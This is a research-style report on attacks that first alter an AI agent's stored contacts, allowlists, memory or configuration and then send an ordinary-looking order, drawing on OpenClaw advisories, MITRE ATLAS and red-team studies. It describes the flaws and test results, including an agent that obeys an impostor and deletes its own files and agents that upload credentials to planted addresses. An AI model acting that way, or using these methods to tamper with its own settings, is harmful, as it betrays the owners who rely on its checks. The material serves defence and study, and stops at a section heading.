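# Attacks that change an AI agent's settings or trusted contacts before giving it a malicious instruction

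## What it means to change an agent's settings before giving it an order

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it send mail, run commands or pay invoices. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, cannot watch every action, so the agent software relies on stored settings that record what the operator wants. These include contact records, allowlists (lists of senders, commands or destinations that the software accepts without further checks), permissions, instruction files that the agent reads when it starts work, memory from earlier sessions, and the passwords and tokens it uses to log in to other systems. The software consults these settings whenever a message arrives, so anyone who can edit them can change what the agent will do without changing the model.

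An attack of this kind has two stages. In the planting stage, also called pre-positioning, the attacker changes a stored setting to prepare access or trust for later use. In the use stage, which may come an hour or a month later, the attacker sends a request that the agent accepts because of the changed setting. That request can be short, polite and free of tricks.

### How a message comes to count as an order

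Much of the public evidence comes from OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer or on a server, and the owner talks to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the seven components the paper describes, the gateway matters most here. This control program connects the messaging apps to everything else, keeps the connections open, routes each message, and handles authentication and access control. Behind it, a runtime gathers the context, calls the language model the owner has chosen, and uses tools to carry out the model's choices. The settings are stored in a folder in the owner's home directory, as a configuration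 file, some credentials and a small database.

When a stranger writes to the agent, the messaging app supplies an identifier, such as a phone number or an account number, and the gateway looks for it in the stored settings. If the gateway finds no match, the result depends on another setting, for which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* gives four values. Under the default, pairing, the stranger receives a code that expires after an hour, and the message goes no further until the owner approves the code. The owner can instead block unknown senders, admit everybody, or switch direct messages off. After an approval, the sender's identifier becomes a row in the database, which OpenClaw's *Pairing* tells owners to treat as sensitive because "these rows gate access to your assistant".

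If the sender is known, the software combines the instruction files, any memory that seems relevant, the recent conversation, and the new message into the text that the model will read. The software has finished checking who sent the message by the time the model reads it. The model then proposes an action, which the software may compare with the permission settings before carrying it out.

This sequence involves two checks, authentication and authorisation. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device" and authorisation as verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". OpenClaw keeps the two separate. Once the agent has an owner on record, approving a new sender only lets that person chat. A separate entry names the command owner, who may change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve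 commands.

The agent looks up both who a sender is and what they may order in the same folder. The phone network can report a number correctly, but the agent relies on a contact record to link that number to the finance director, and on a permission entry to establish that the finance director may order payments. Standards bodies are still working out how these checks should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings, each with its own open questions. Most of these concern how an agent proves its identity to other systems. How the agent knows who is giving it orders comes up mainly in the questions about tying an agent's actions to a human's approval.

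In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, its developers tell owners to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's stored state or configuration as a trusted operator. They write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They also rank their protections, starting with who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and last the model itself, which they assume attackers can manipulate.

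That position is reasonable when one person runs an agent on their own machine, because an intruder who can already write to the owner's home folder could do more harm in other ways than by editing a contact list. But the agent can often write to that folder too. Wang and colleagues list direct access to the file system and command line among OpenClaw's defining features, so an attacker who can steer the agent may not need to log in to the machine to edit the list.

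### The accounts agent

A company's accounts agent might pay suppliers on the finance director's instructions and keep the director's phone number on file. On Monday, an attacker replaces that number with their own. They do nothing more until Thursday, when they message the agent from the new number and order a payment.

The gateway looks up the sender's number and finds the finance director. The permission settings allow the finance director to order payments, and the agent's instructions are to pay what the director approves. The model sees an ordinary business request from the right person and makes the transfer. Every check works as designed and passes, and the log shows the finance director ordering a payment.

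Before Monday's change, the gateway would have stopped the attacker's message because it came from an unknown number, and the change alone would have lost the company nothing. A defence that judges one event at a time would struggle to catch this attack, because people do change their phone numbers and finance directors do order payments. Replacing the number leaves a sign, since the agent won't recognise the number on the real director's next message. An attacker who added a second number and kept the old one would avoid this.

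The attacker could make Monday's change by logging in to the machine, by simply asking the agent to update a contact, or by exploiting a flaw in the agent software. Researchers have measured how often asking the agent works. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a case from 1 February 2026 in which one click on a crafted link let a web page reach the victim's local OpenClaw gateway, change the agent's configuration, and escape its sandbox. An attacker in that position could turn off the request for the user's confirmation and then run commands on the machine. The whole sequence took milliseconds, so the gap between Monday and Thursday is convenient for the attacker but is not part of the definition. An attack is two-stage if the later request depends on the earlier change.

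Because the malicious request depends on the earlier change, defences either put safeguards on that change or confirm the request through a channel that the altered record does not control. If the attacker has replaced the director's number in the agent's contacts, calling that number to confirm the request would reach the attacker.

### Injection, memory poisoning and settings tampering

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, uses text in a message, file or web page that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A one-off attack like this changes nothing on disk, and the line has no further effect once the model finishes with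 the CV.

An allowlist of senders does not keep such text out. OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from what text reaches the model, and by default the model receives quoted replies and thread history even from people who are not on the list.

Memory poisoning changes what an agent believes by putting a false statement into the notes it carries between sessions. The agent later retrieves the statement as though it were its own knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that the statement can keep influencing the agent long after its original source has gone. OpenClaw was especially vulnerable in early 2026. MITRE found that it stored scraped web pages, the user's commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates.

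Settings tampering changes whom the agent trusts or what it may do. The accounts agent can illustrate all three.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long it lasts | With the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off prompt injection | Only the text in front of the model | Until the task or conversation ends | An invoice contains hidden text ordering a payment |
| Memory poisoning | What the agent believes | Until someone corrects the note | A false note records that a supplier has changed banks |
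| Settings tampering | Whom the agent trusts, or what it may do | Until someone restores the setting | The attacker's number stands in for the director's |

The model judges a poisoned memory each time the agent retrieves it, and may reject a note that looks odd. But ordinary code reads a changed allowlist, finds a match and lets the message in, so a better model gives little protection at that point. The distinction is less clear when an agent keeps its contacts in memory instead of in a settings file, because a note giving the finance director's new number changes both what the agent believes and whom it trusts.

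Prompt injection can also be used to change an agent's settings. An advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, covers versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.23, in which the model could alter the gateway's configuration through a tool meant only for the owner. A manually maintained list of protected settings was supposed to limit the damage, but the configuration grew to include settings the list didn't cover. Injected text could therefore lead the model to make unsafe changes to command execution, credential forwarding or the operator's own policy controls, and those changes could survive a restart. Version 2026.4.23 instead uses an allowlist and refuses changes to any setting not on it.

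Whether an injection rewrites a security setting or only produces a silly answer affects whether it counts as a bug. OpenClaw's developers close reports that show only prompt injection, and ask reporters to show a bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

### The MITRE ATLAS entries

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists settings tampering as "Modify AI Agent Configuration" (AML.T0081). It defines the attack as modifying "the configuration files for AI agents on a system". The changes outlast any single agent and apply to every agent that shares the configuration. They may affect the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), the agent's knowledge sources or the settings of connected tools. An attacker could use them to redirect output to a malicious service, embed covert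 instructions that leak data, or weaken security controls. The entry specifically mentions controls that require human oversight before the agent does something harmful.

A related technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (AML.T0080), covers manipulation of the context that the model reads. The attacker plants instructions or preferences either in memory that carries over between sessions or in a conversation thread, where they last as long as the thread does. If several people share the thread, as in a Slack channel, one participant's malicious message can affect how the agent later treats the others.

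MITRE created both entries on 30 September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists them in data release 5.0.0, and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the 14 agent-related techniques and sub-techniques in that release. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the July 2026 data, both entries were graded "demonstrated", while Impersonation, the entry closest to Thursday's message in the accounts example, was graded "realized".

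In a February 2026 study of OpenClaw, MITRE listed changes to the agent's configuration among the common techniques, alongside prompt injection and tool abuse. It classed configuration changes as a way of evading defences and listed their countermeasures only as "Still Under Investigation". For context poisoning, which it classed as a way of keeping a foothold, it listed several countermeasures, including hardening the memory and logging the agent's activity.

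ATLAS separates AML.T0080 from AML.T0081 mostly by where the change is made, which helps people who have to find and repair it. The distinction matters less to the victim of a false payment. If the accounts agent reads its contacts from a configuration file, Monday's edit belongs under AML.T0081, but if the agent keeps them in memory, the same edit looks like AML.T0080. The definition of AML.T0081 also includes tampering with knowledge sources, so the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

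### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing firm Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. According to the paper, one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

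Hardy found no faulty line of code. The problem, as he put it, was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. It wrote statistics using its own permission and debugging output on the user's behalf, but both requests reached the operating system from the same program. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they could already write to.

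David C argues that a conventional confused deputy can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it receives its instructions and data as one stream of text with no inherent difference between them. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the permissions a stranger has.

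This diagnosis is right for Monday in the accounts example, at least if the attacker got the agent to make the change. The agent had legitimate power to edit contacts and used it on behalf of someone who had none. The privilege-dropping rule would have stopped it. On Thursday, by contrast, the agent acts for one master and uses that master's authority, but it mistakes someone else for that master. The rule would give Thursday's sender the finance director's privileges, because it depends on knowing who the sender is, and the agent gets that from the record the attacker changed.

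## Adding an attacker to the list of approved senders

An attacker who adds a new contact is harder to notice than one who replaces the finance director's number. Most of the public evidence again comes from OpenClaw, where several flaws in 2026 let people with limited access add senders and devices to the approved lists.

### How OpenClaw admits people and devices

In OpenClaw, each messaging channel has one allowlist for direct messages and another for group chats. The owner can admit a sender to direct messages by writing the sender's identifier into the configuration file or by approving a pairing code. Each account on a channel can have at most three pending pairing requests, which keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, and approval applies only to direct messages. OpenClaw stores written entries in the configuration file and pairing approvals in its database, so the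 owner has to check both to see who can reach the agent.

Owners can also define a named group of trusted senders and use it in several channels' allowlists. This saves work, but adding one attacker to the group gives that attacker access to every channel that uses it.

OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". A stranger on the accounts agent's list could therefore ask for a payment, and only the model's judgement or a separate rule about payments could stop it. The same list usually also determines who can use chat commands, which are typed shortcuts that the gateway's code handles without consulting the model. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands*, the owner can write a separate list of people who may use commands. Without one, the channel allowlists and pairing approvals determine who may use them.

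Approving a sender does not normally make them the agent's owner, but according to OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI*, approving a pairing code from the command line does so if the agent has no owner on record. The first approval on a new installation therefore deserves more care than any later one. In the browser dashboard, making the sender the owner is a separate checkbox that only an administrator can use.

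Phones, scripts and the dashboard don't go through a messaging app. They connect to the gateway directly, and each holds a token whose scopes determine what it may do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* sets out the division:

- Write scope lets a client send messages and use the agent's tools.
- Approvals scope lets it answer the agent's requests to run commands.
- Pairing scope lets it manage devices, though it cannot give a new device any scope that it lacks itself.
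- Administrator scope includes all the others, and changing the configuration requires it.

A client with write scope can talk to the agent but is not allowed to decide who else may talk to it. Several of the 2026 flaws let such clients make that decision anyway.

### Changing the list without the right to change it

The table lists the flaws in the order OpenClaw's developers fixed them. Identifiers beginning with GHSA come from GitHub's advisory database, and those beginning with CVE come from the international catalogue of software flaws.

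| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | Record that changes | What the attacker gains | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-pjvx-rx66-r3fg | An approved user who can edit allowlists | Stored sender approvals | A sender approved for one account also gets in on the default account | 2026.3.7 |
| CVE-2026-35621 | A client with write scope | Direct-message and group allowlists, stored approvals | Lasting access for any sender the attacker picks | 2026.3.24 |
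| GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v | An approved sender who isn't the owner | Another channel's allowlist | A way to try admitting senders on that channel | 2026.4.8 |
| GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5 | An approved sender who isn't the owner | Paired devices | A code that connects a device to the gateway | 2026.5.4 |
| CVE-2026-35674 | A client with write scope | Allowlists, plugins and other configuration | Changes reserved to administrators | 2026.5.18 |
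| CVE-2026-53817 | Someone who can reach the dashboard's pairing step | Paired devices | A lasting administrator token | 2026.5.22 |

CVE-2026-35621 shows the mechanism most fully. The attacker controls a client with write scope, such as a script set up to post messages to the agent. If the client asks the gateway directly to change the configuration, the gateway rejects the request because the client lacks administrator scope. OSV's *OpenClaw* advisory, GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9, describes how the client could make the same change through chat. Write scope lets the client send a chat message containing the command for editing allowlists. The gateway wraps the message in an internal record that includes the client's scopes and marks the sender as authorised to use commands. The code behind the command checks the mark but not the scopes, so it edits the configuration, validates the result and writes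 it to disk.

The developers had already added the missing check to the neighbouring commands that change the configuration and plugins, but had overlooked the allowlist command. The recommended fix was to require administrator scope before the command writes anything. OpenClaw also has a switch that blocks configuration changes from a particular channel. The advisory recommends keeping this switch, but it cannot replace the scope check because it does not distinguish a write-scoped client from an administrator.

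An attacker with write scope can already message the agent, but a place on the allowlist can outlast that access. The new entry names a messaging account and isn't linked to the client that created it, so if the owner later notices the suspicious script and revokes its token, the account stays on the list.

OSV also holds GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83, which appeared less than seven minutes after the first advisory and describes the same flaw, with the same command, route through chat, missing check and fixed version. OSV's second advisory (2026) adds that the flaw dates back to version 2026.1.20 and that the command could write to the stored pairing approvals as well as the configuration file. Deleting an unfamiliar entry from the configuration file after an attack would therefore leave a stored approval in place. Only the first advisory carries the CVE number. The second reporter compared the finding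 with three older advisories to rule out a duplicate, but GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9 was not among them. A count of OpenClaw's flaws based on the number of advisories would include this one twice.

The check then failed again in a different way. The first advisory had recommended requiring administrator scope for messages from the gateway's internal channels. GitLab's *OpenClaw* advisory (2026) on CVE-2026-35674 describes how a chat request could inherit an external route, for example from a conversation begun in a messaging app. The gateway then checked the command as if it had come from outside, while the request still carried the client's lower scopes. According to OSV's May 2026 record, a write-scoped client could use this to change allowlists, plugins and the configuration until version 2026.5.18, eight weeks after the first fix.

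*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) identifies a common cause of these repeated failures. It classifies 470 advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and finds that OpenClaw mostly enforces trust separately at each place in the code where it matters, with no single policy that every request must pass. Developers can therefore forget the check each time they add a command or route. CVE-2026-35621 fits this account, since other chat commands had the same omission before the allowlist command did.

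#### Other accounts and other channels

A company may run several accounts on one messaging service, such as one number for customers and a default number for staff. GHSA-pjvx-rx66-r3fg describes a flaw in OpenClaw's allowlist command, which could read the approvals for a chosen account correctly but saved new ones without the account's name, in an older, shared list. The default account still used that list, so a sender approved for one account could silently gain access to the default account too, according to GitLab's March 2026 advisory. An owner who approved a customer in good faith could therefore have let that customer message the staff agent. OpenClaw now stores each approval under both its channel and its account, and no longer merges the old files when it reads the list.

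In GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v, a sender the owner had approved on one channel could try to edit another channel's allowlist, a change the command should have accepted only from the owner. For example, a contractor approved on the company's Slack might have added a private Telegram account to keep access after the contract ended. GitLab's April 2026 advisory states only that such a sender "could attempt" these writes.

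#### From chat guest to connected device

The two device flaws led to a different kind of access. A paired device has its own token and connects directly to the gateway, so removing a person from every chat allowlist does not disconnect their device.

OpenClaw lets an owner connect a phone by asking the agent, in chat, for a set-up code. Before version 2026.5.4, any approved sender could ask for one. GitLab's July 2026 advisory on GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5 confirms that the sender needed neither owner status nor administrator or pairing scope. The permissions a device received in exchange for the code depended on the version. In documentation from July 2026, OpenClaw listed write and approvals scope among them and deliberately left out administrator scope. If the affected versions worked the same way, an approved sender could have connected a device able to answer the agent's requests to run commands.

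Such a client would also have met the starting condition for CVE-2026-35674, which had not yet been fixed. In principle, a guest could then have edited the allowlists, although neither advisory describes this combination. Over a secure connection, a set-up code now grants administrator scope to a phone unless the owner chooses limited access, so the same mistake would do more damage today.

CVE-2026-53817 affected gateways that owners had opened to their local network, or whose dashboard several people reached with one shared token. During pairing, the gateway trusted callers that appeared to be local, and a caller could fake that appearance. According to the *OpenClaw* advisory from Corgea, which sells code-scanning tools, this let an attacker turn temporary or shared access into a lasting administrator token. Owners normally replace a shared token they suspect has leaked, but the attacker's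 token kept working unless they also removed the paired device. The attacker needed enough access to reach the pairing step, and GitLab notes that the flaw did not expose gateways to unauthenticated callers on the internet.

### Changing the name that the list is checked against

Each of the attacks above alters a record the gateway keeps. An attacker may also be able to leave that record unchanged and alter the sender information that the gateway checks against it. This works if the list identifies senders by something they can choose, such as a display name.

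Before version 2026.5.3, OpenClaw's Slack allowlist accepted display names, which any workspace member can change. A member who knew or guessed a name on the list could adopt it and receive the access meant for someone else (CVE-2026-53823). *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names*, by the security-testing firm SecureLayer7, explains that the repaired version accepts only Slack's fixed user IDs by default. Owners can switch name matching back on, though the documentation reserves that option for emergencies. An attacker who can edit the configuration could also switch it on, restoring the vulnerability without adding anyone to the list. SecureLayer7 also lists build 2026.5.3-1 as vulnerable, so a later release is safer.

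The mistake was already familiar by then. Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined 35 advisories about messaging channels and traced 13 of them to names or handles that users can change. The 13 covered Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord and several other services. The total for the year is probably higher, because the 35 match the team's February count of channel advisories, which had risen to 119 by April. Matrix, a chat network on their list, later had another display-name flaw, CVE-2026-53811, which GitLab lists as fixed in version 2026.5.7.

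In the Telegram case, the developers had tested matching by username, and the test passed. It checked that the right person could get in, but nobody had asked who else might use that name. Telegram users can also give up a username, and somebody else may then claim it. An owner who listed a trusted contact by username could therefore admit a stranger even if the list hadn't changed and the contact had done nothing wrong.

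The repair for Telegram removed username matching and came with a tool that replaces each listed username with the account's permanent number, so that owners' contacts would not be suddenly locked out. The tool uses whichever account holds the username when it runs. If an impostor had already claimed the name, the conversion would make the impostor's access permanent, so owners should confirm each converted entry with the person it is meant to represent.

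Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to developers writing the software for each messaging service separately, with no common function for identifying senders. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. That seems right for display names, because every affected service documents which of its identifiers are permanent.

#### The false owner in *Agents of Chaos*

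Software made the comparison in the Slack and Telegram cases, but the language model made it in a test reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents, mainly through the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and directed such requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, did not match Chris's.

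The researcher, still using the false name, next opened a private channel with Ash. There, the agent could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded in it. It judged the researcher mainly by display name and tone, made no further checks, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then complied with requests to shut down the system and delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it dealt with. The researcher also renamed the agent and gave a new person administrative access by adding instructions to the text the agent worked from.

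A single agent's failure shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often. These agents also ran with unusually few restrictions, including free use of the command line and permission to edit their own instructions. Still, comparing the two channels is informative because the agent, the attacker and the false name were the same in both. In the first channel, the agent could compare the new message with earlier ones from the same account, while in the second it could compare only the name.

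### Where a fixed ID helps

Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's Discord user ID, as well as the display name, in the instructions that the agent receives in every conversation. Ash could then have checked the ID in the private channel. Discord assigns the ID and users cannot change it, so an attacker who copies the owner's name still has a different ID. The same reasoning supports the Slack fix. Shapira and colleagues add that an agent working across many services may not find an equally reliable identifier on each one.

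A fixed ID shows which account sent a message, but it offers no protection once someone has edited the list of accounts the agent trusts. An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-35621 could add their own permanent numeric Telegram ID to the list and then message the agent from their own account, without impersonating anyone.

An attacker can also exploit the two weaknesses in sequence, as happened with Ash. The researcher used a false name to get into the conversation, then used that access to change who was in charge. Storing the owner's ID in the instruction files would have blocked the first step. But Ash could edit those files, so an attacker who got past the first step another way could have had Ash replace the stored ID too.

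Fixed IDs also make a list harder to read. An owner may spot an unfamiliar name at once but will struggle to spot one extra number among ten. Keeping a name beside each number as a comment solves this, provided the software never uses the comment to decide who is approved. The numbers help investigators, because an entry added by an attacker still identifies the same account however often its holder changes name.

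### Who could use these flaws, and how serious they are

Most of these attacks require some existing access. CVE-2026-35621 and CVE-2026-35674 required an authenticated client with write scope, and the cross-channel, cross-account and set-up-code flaws required an approved sender. The name-change attacks required less access. On Slack, workspace membership was enough, and the attacker posing as Chris only had to be able to message the agent. An outsider with no access could have used CVE-2026-25253, the flaw behind the one-click attack in MITRE's case study, but that attack targeted approval settings, not sender lists.

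The list-editing flaws therefore posed little risk to one person running an agent alone, with no other approved senders and no limited clients, unless an attacker first stole a token. Teams were at greater risk because they routinely give limited access to colleagues, contractors and scripts. None of the advisories reports an attack on a real user. On 15 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Slack flaw, but judged that a successful attack would give total control of the affected component. Its assessment is included in *OpenClaw < 2026.5.3* (2026), a record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

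OpenClaw's maintainers say the product is an assistant under its user's control and was never meant to keep hostile users apart. They support one gateway for one owner or for a team whose members trust each other, and tell everyone else to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. They close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. They describe even the scopes as guardrails among trusted operators that do not isolate one person from another. In May 2026 OpenClaw still described a "single-user, personal-assistant model" and did not mention teams, so the position has softened slightly since then.

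The maintainers still accepted the flaws in the table as flaws. The report behind GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 gives the clearest argument for this. OpenClaw already distinguishes write scope from administrator scope and enforces the difference in its other commands, so the reporter was asking for a missing check on an existing boundary, not a new boundary. A write-scoped client that edits the allowlist crosses that boundary, whereas an approved sender who asks the agent to do something harmful crosses no boundary that OpenClaw is meant to enforce. The maintainers also do not treat the model as trusted. OSV describes the earlier flaw in the owner's configuration tool as crossing a boundary between model and operator, so even when only one person uses the gateway, the model should not control its settings.

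The trust model affects the published severity scores, which run from 0 to 10. GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v received 3.3, and its advisory explicitly does not assume a multi-tenant service. The score was calculated with no loss of integrity, meaning no unauthorised changes to data, although the flaw involved unauthorised changes to an allowlist. An operator whose accounts agent takes orders through several channels could reasonably treat the flaw as more serious than a 3.3.

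CVE-2026-35621 scored 7.1 in OSV's April 2026 record and 6.5 in the duplicate advisory, which use different versions of the scoring system. Both scores count serious damage to integrity and none to confidentiality or availability. They cover the edit to the list but not what the new sender does next. The Matrix display-name flaw scored 8.8, with serious damage in all three categories, because its score includes what an impostor can do after getting in.

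The lower score is defensible, because a client with write scope can already use the agent's tools and so gains less from an allowlist entry than a stranger gains from a false name. But the score also reflects a habit of assessing only the step that plants the entry. If the accounts agent pays whoever is on its list, the harm from an extra entry is the payment that follows, so an operator deciding how quickly to upgrade should start from what an approved sender can make the agent do.

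## Planting a trusted contact or destination in the agent's memory

An attacker who only wants the owner's data may be able to get it by planting an address in the notes that the agent keeps about its owner, without being on the list of approved senders who can give the agent orders. The attacker then waits until the owner asks for something that uses the address. That request comes from the owner's own account, so it passes every check on the sender, and the agent delivers the result to the attacker.

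OpenClaw keeps these notes in plain text files. USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md holds facts and habits the agent has picked up. AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md describe how the agent should behave. OpenClaw loads them all into the model's context at the start of each session, and the agent edits them as it learns. An owner who says once that invoices go to a particular bookkeeper shouldn't have to say it again.

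### How a note becomes a permission

In the clearest example, from *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) got an OpenClaw agent to save a web address they controlled as the owner's backup location in USER.md, its profile of the owner. In a later session, they asked the agent to copy the login keys for its online services to the backup location. The agent, which had refused before the change, found the address in the profile and uploaded the keys without asking.

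Before sending a file, an agent has to judge how sensitive the file is and whether the recipient may have it. The planted address affected only the judgement about the recipient. According to Wang, Tu and colleagues, the agent still recognised that uploading credentials was sensitive, but considered the destination authorised because the owner's profile listed it. A model better at recognising sensitive data would probably have done the same.

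The request doesn't have to mention the attacker's address either, because the owner can say "my backup location" and the agent will get the address from its memory. In the accounts example, the false note about a supplier's new bank could redirect a payment that the real finance director ordered. Storing the director's fixed user ID doesn't prevent this, because the director did send the message.

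An attacker can also plant a false record of the owner's habits. Wang, Tu and colleagues had the agent record in MEMORY.md that the owner regularly refunded customers in batches. When the agent then received a casual request for the usual refunds, it issued them without asking for confirmation. Without the false record, it treated a batch of refunds as a significant financial step and asked first.

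The researchers consider planted contacts harder to detect than planted habits. Someone can check a claimed refund habit against the payment records, but no outside record can contradict a preference about whom to trust. The address itself is still checkable, because the agent's logs would show that it had never sent a backup there. A check on new recipients at the moment of sending could use those logs.

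Some planted contacts work even if the user never mentions them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which a user gives the agent an outside document and asks a question about it. The document contains a rule, which the agent may store in its memory. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent follows the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which gives the attacker private information from the event.

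### The test on a live OpenClaw agent

Wang, Tu and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, to the payment service Stripe and to the computer's files. They kept Stripe in test mode and controlled every address that received an email. They wrote 12 scenarios by hand. In six, the agent leaks login keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or medical notes. In the other six, it does damage that is hard to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions, emailing a contract termination in the owner's name or deleting its own workspace.

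The researchers tested each model on 88 cases. Twelve planted nothing and served as a baseline. Another 24 planted a false fact or habit in MEMORY.md or earlier in the same conversation, and 26 altered the files that describe the owner and the agent, which the researchers call identity files. The last 26 installed a malicious skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that gives the agent a new ability. The researchers sent the prompts through Telegram and ran every case five times.

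An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking. This was confirmed from outside the agent, for example by checking that an email had arrived or that Stripe had recorded a refund. The attack failed if the agent refused or asked for confirmation or missing details. This standard may make the agent look safer against planted destinations than it is, because an owner whose agent asks whether to send the keys to the backup location will quite likely say yes.

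The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

| What the attacker planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| A change to the identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| A false fact or habit | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
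| A malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Even without planting, the agents carried out roughly a tenth to a third of the harmful requests, so the effect of planting is the rise above that level. Changing the identity files raised the rate by 59 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 points for Opus 4.6. The relative increases were similar, as both rates more than tripled. The baselines are rough because each of the 12 cases moves the figure by about eight points, and GPT-5.4's baseline had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across the five runs.

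Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture and not in any particular model, because planting made every model less safe. But the choice of model also seems to matter a great deal. In the same table, Opus 4.6 did the harmful thing less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5 when both ran on the same software and faced the same attacks on the identity files.

The argument about architecture is strongest for skills. Opus 4.6 acted on the malicious part of a skill in only 3.3% of attempts when it was text the model had to read, but ran it every time when it was a script. The software doesn't require the model to read a script before running it, so even a careful model can run one without seeing what it does. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused, and it ran them in 77.1% of attempts.

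### Planting rate and use rate

For an attack on the identity files to work, the agent must write the attacker's text into a file and later act on it. The planting rate is the share of attempts in which the agent wrote the text, which the researchers checked by comparing the files before and after. The use rate is the share of attempts in which an agent that already had the text in its files took the harmful action.

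| Model | Planting rate | Use rate | Product of the two | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 33.1% |

The measured end-to-end rate for Opus 4.6 was 33.1%. Multiplying its planting rate by its use rate gives 39.8% (0.654 × 0.608), which is the end-to-end rate one might expect if the agent had to accept the text and then act on it.

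The main reason for the gap is that the numbers come from separate experiments. To measure the use rate, Wang, Tu and colleagues put the text into the files themselves before the session began, so planting succeeded every time. Their wording may have worked better than what the agent writes when it records the same thing itself. Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are unrelated from case to case. If Opus 4.6 mostly accepted the entries it would later decline to act on, the true figure would be lower than the product.

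Sonnet 4.5 showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. This may be because an agent can reject the planted text and still carry out the later request. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in 26.7% of cases even when nothing had been planted. Chance also accounts for some of the differences, since GPT-5.4's end-to-end figure had a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

GPT-5.4 accepted almost every planted entry, then refused about a quarter of the requests that relied on them. Opus 4.6 resisted both the planted entries and the later requests. An operator who measured only the end-to-end rate would miss this difference, which matters because an entry that the agent has accepted but not yet acted on stays in the file for the next attempt.

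The memory results also suggest that models are more likely to act on false information when it is in a file. Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 80.0% of attempts when the false fact was already in MEMORY.md, and in 40.0% when the attacker supplied the false background earlier in the same conversation. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and GPT-5.4 showed hardly any.

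### What the tested defences stopped

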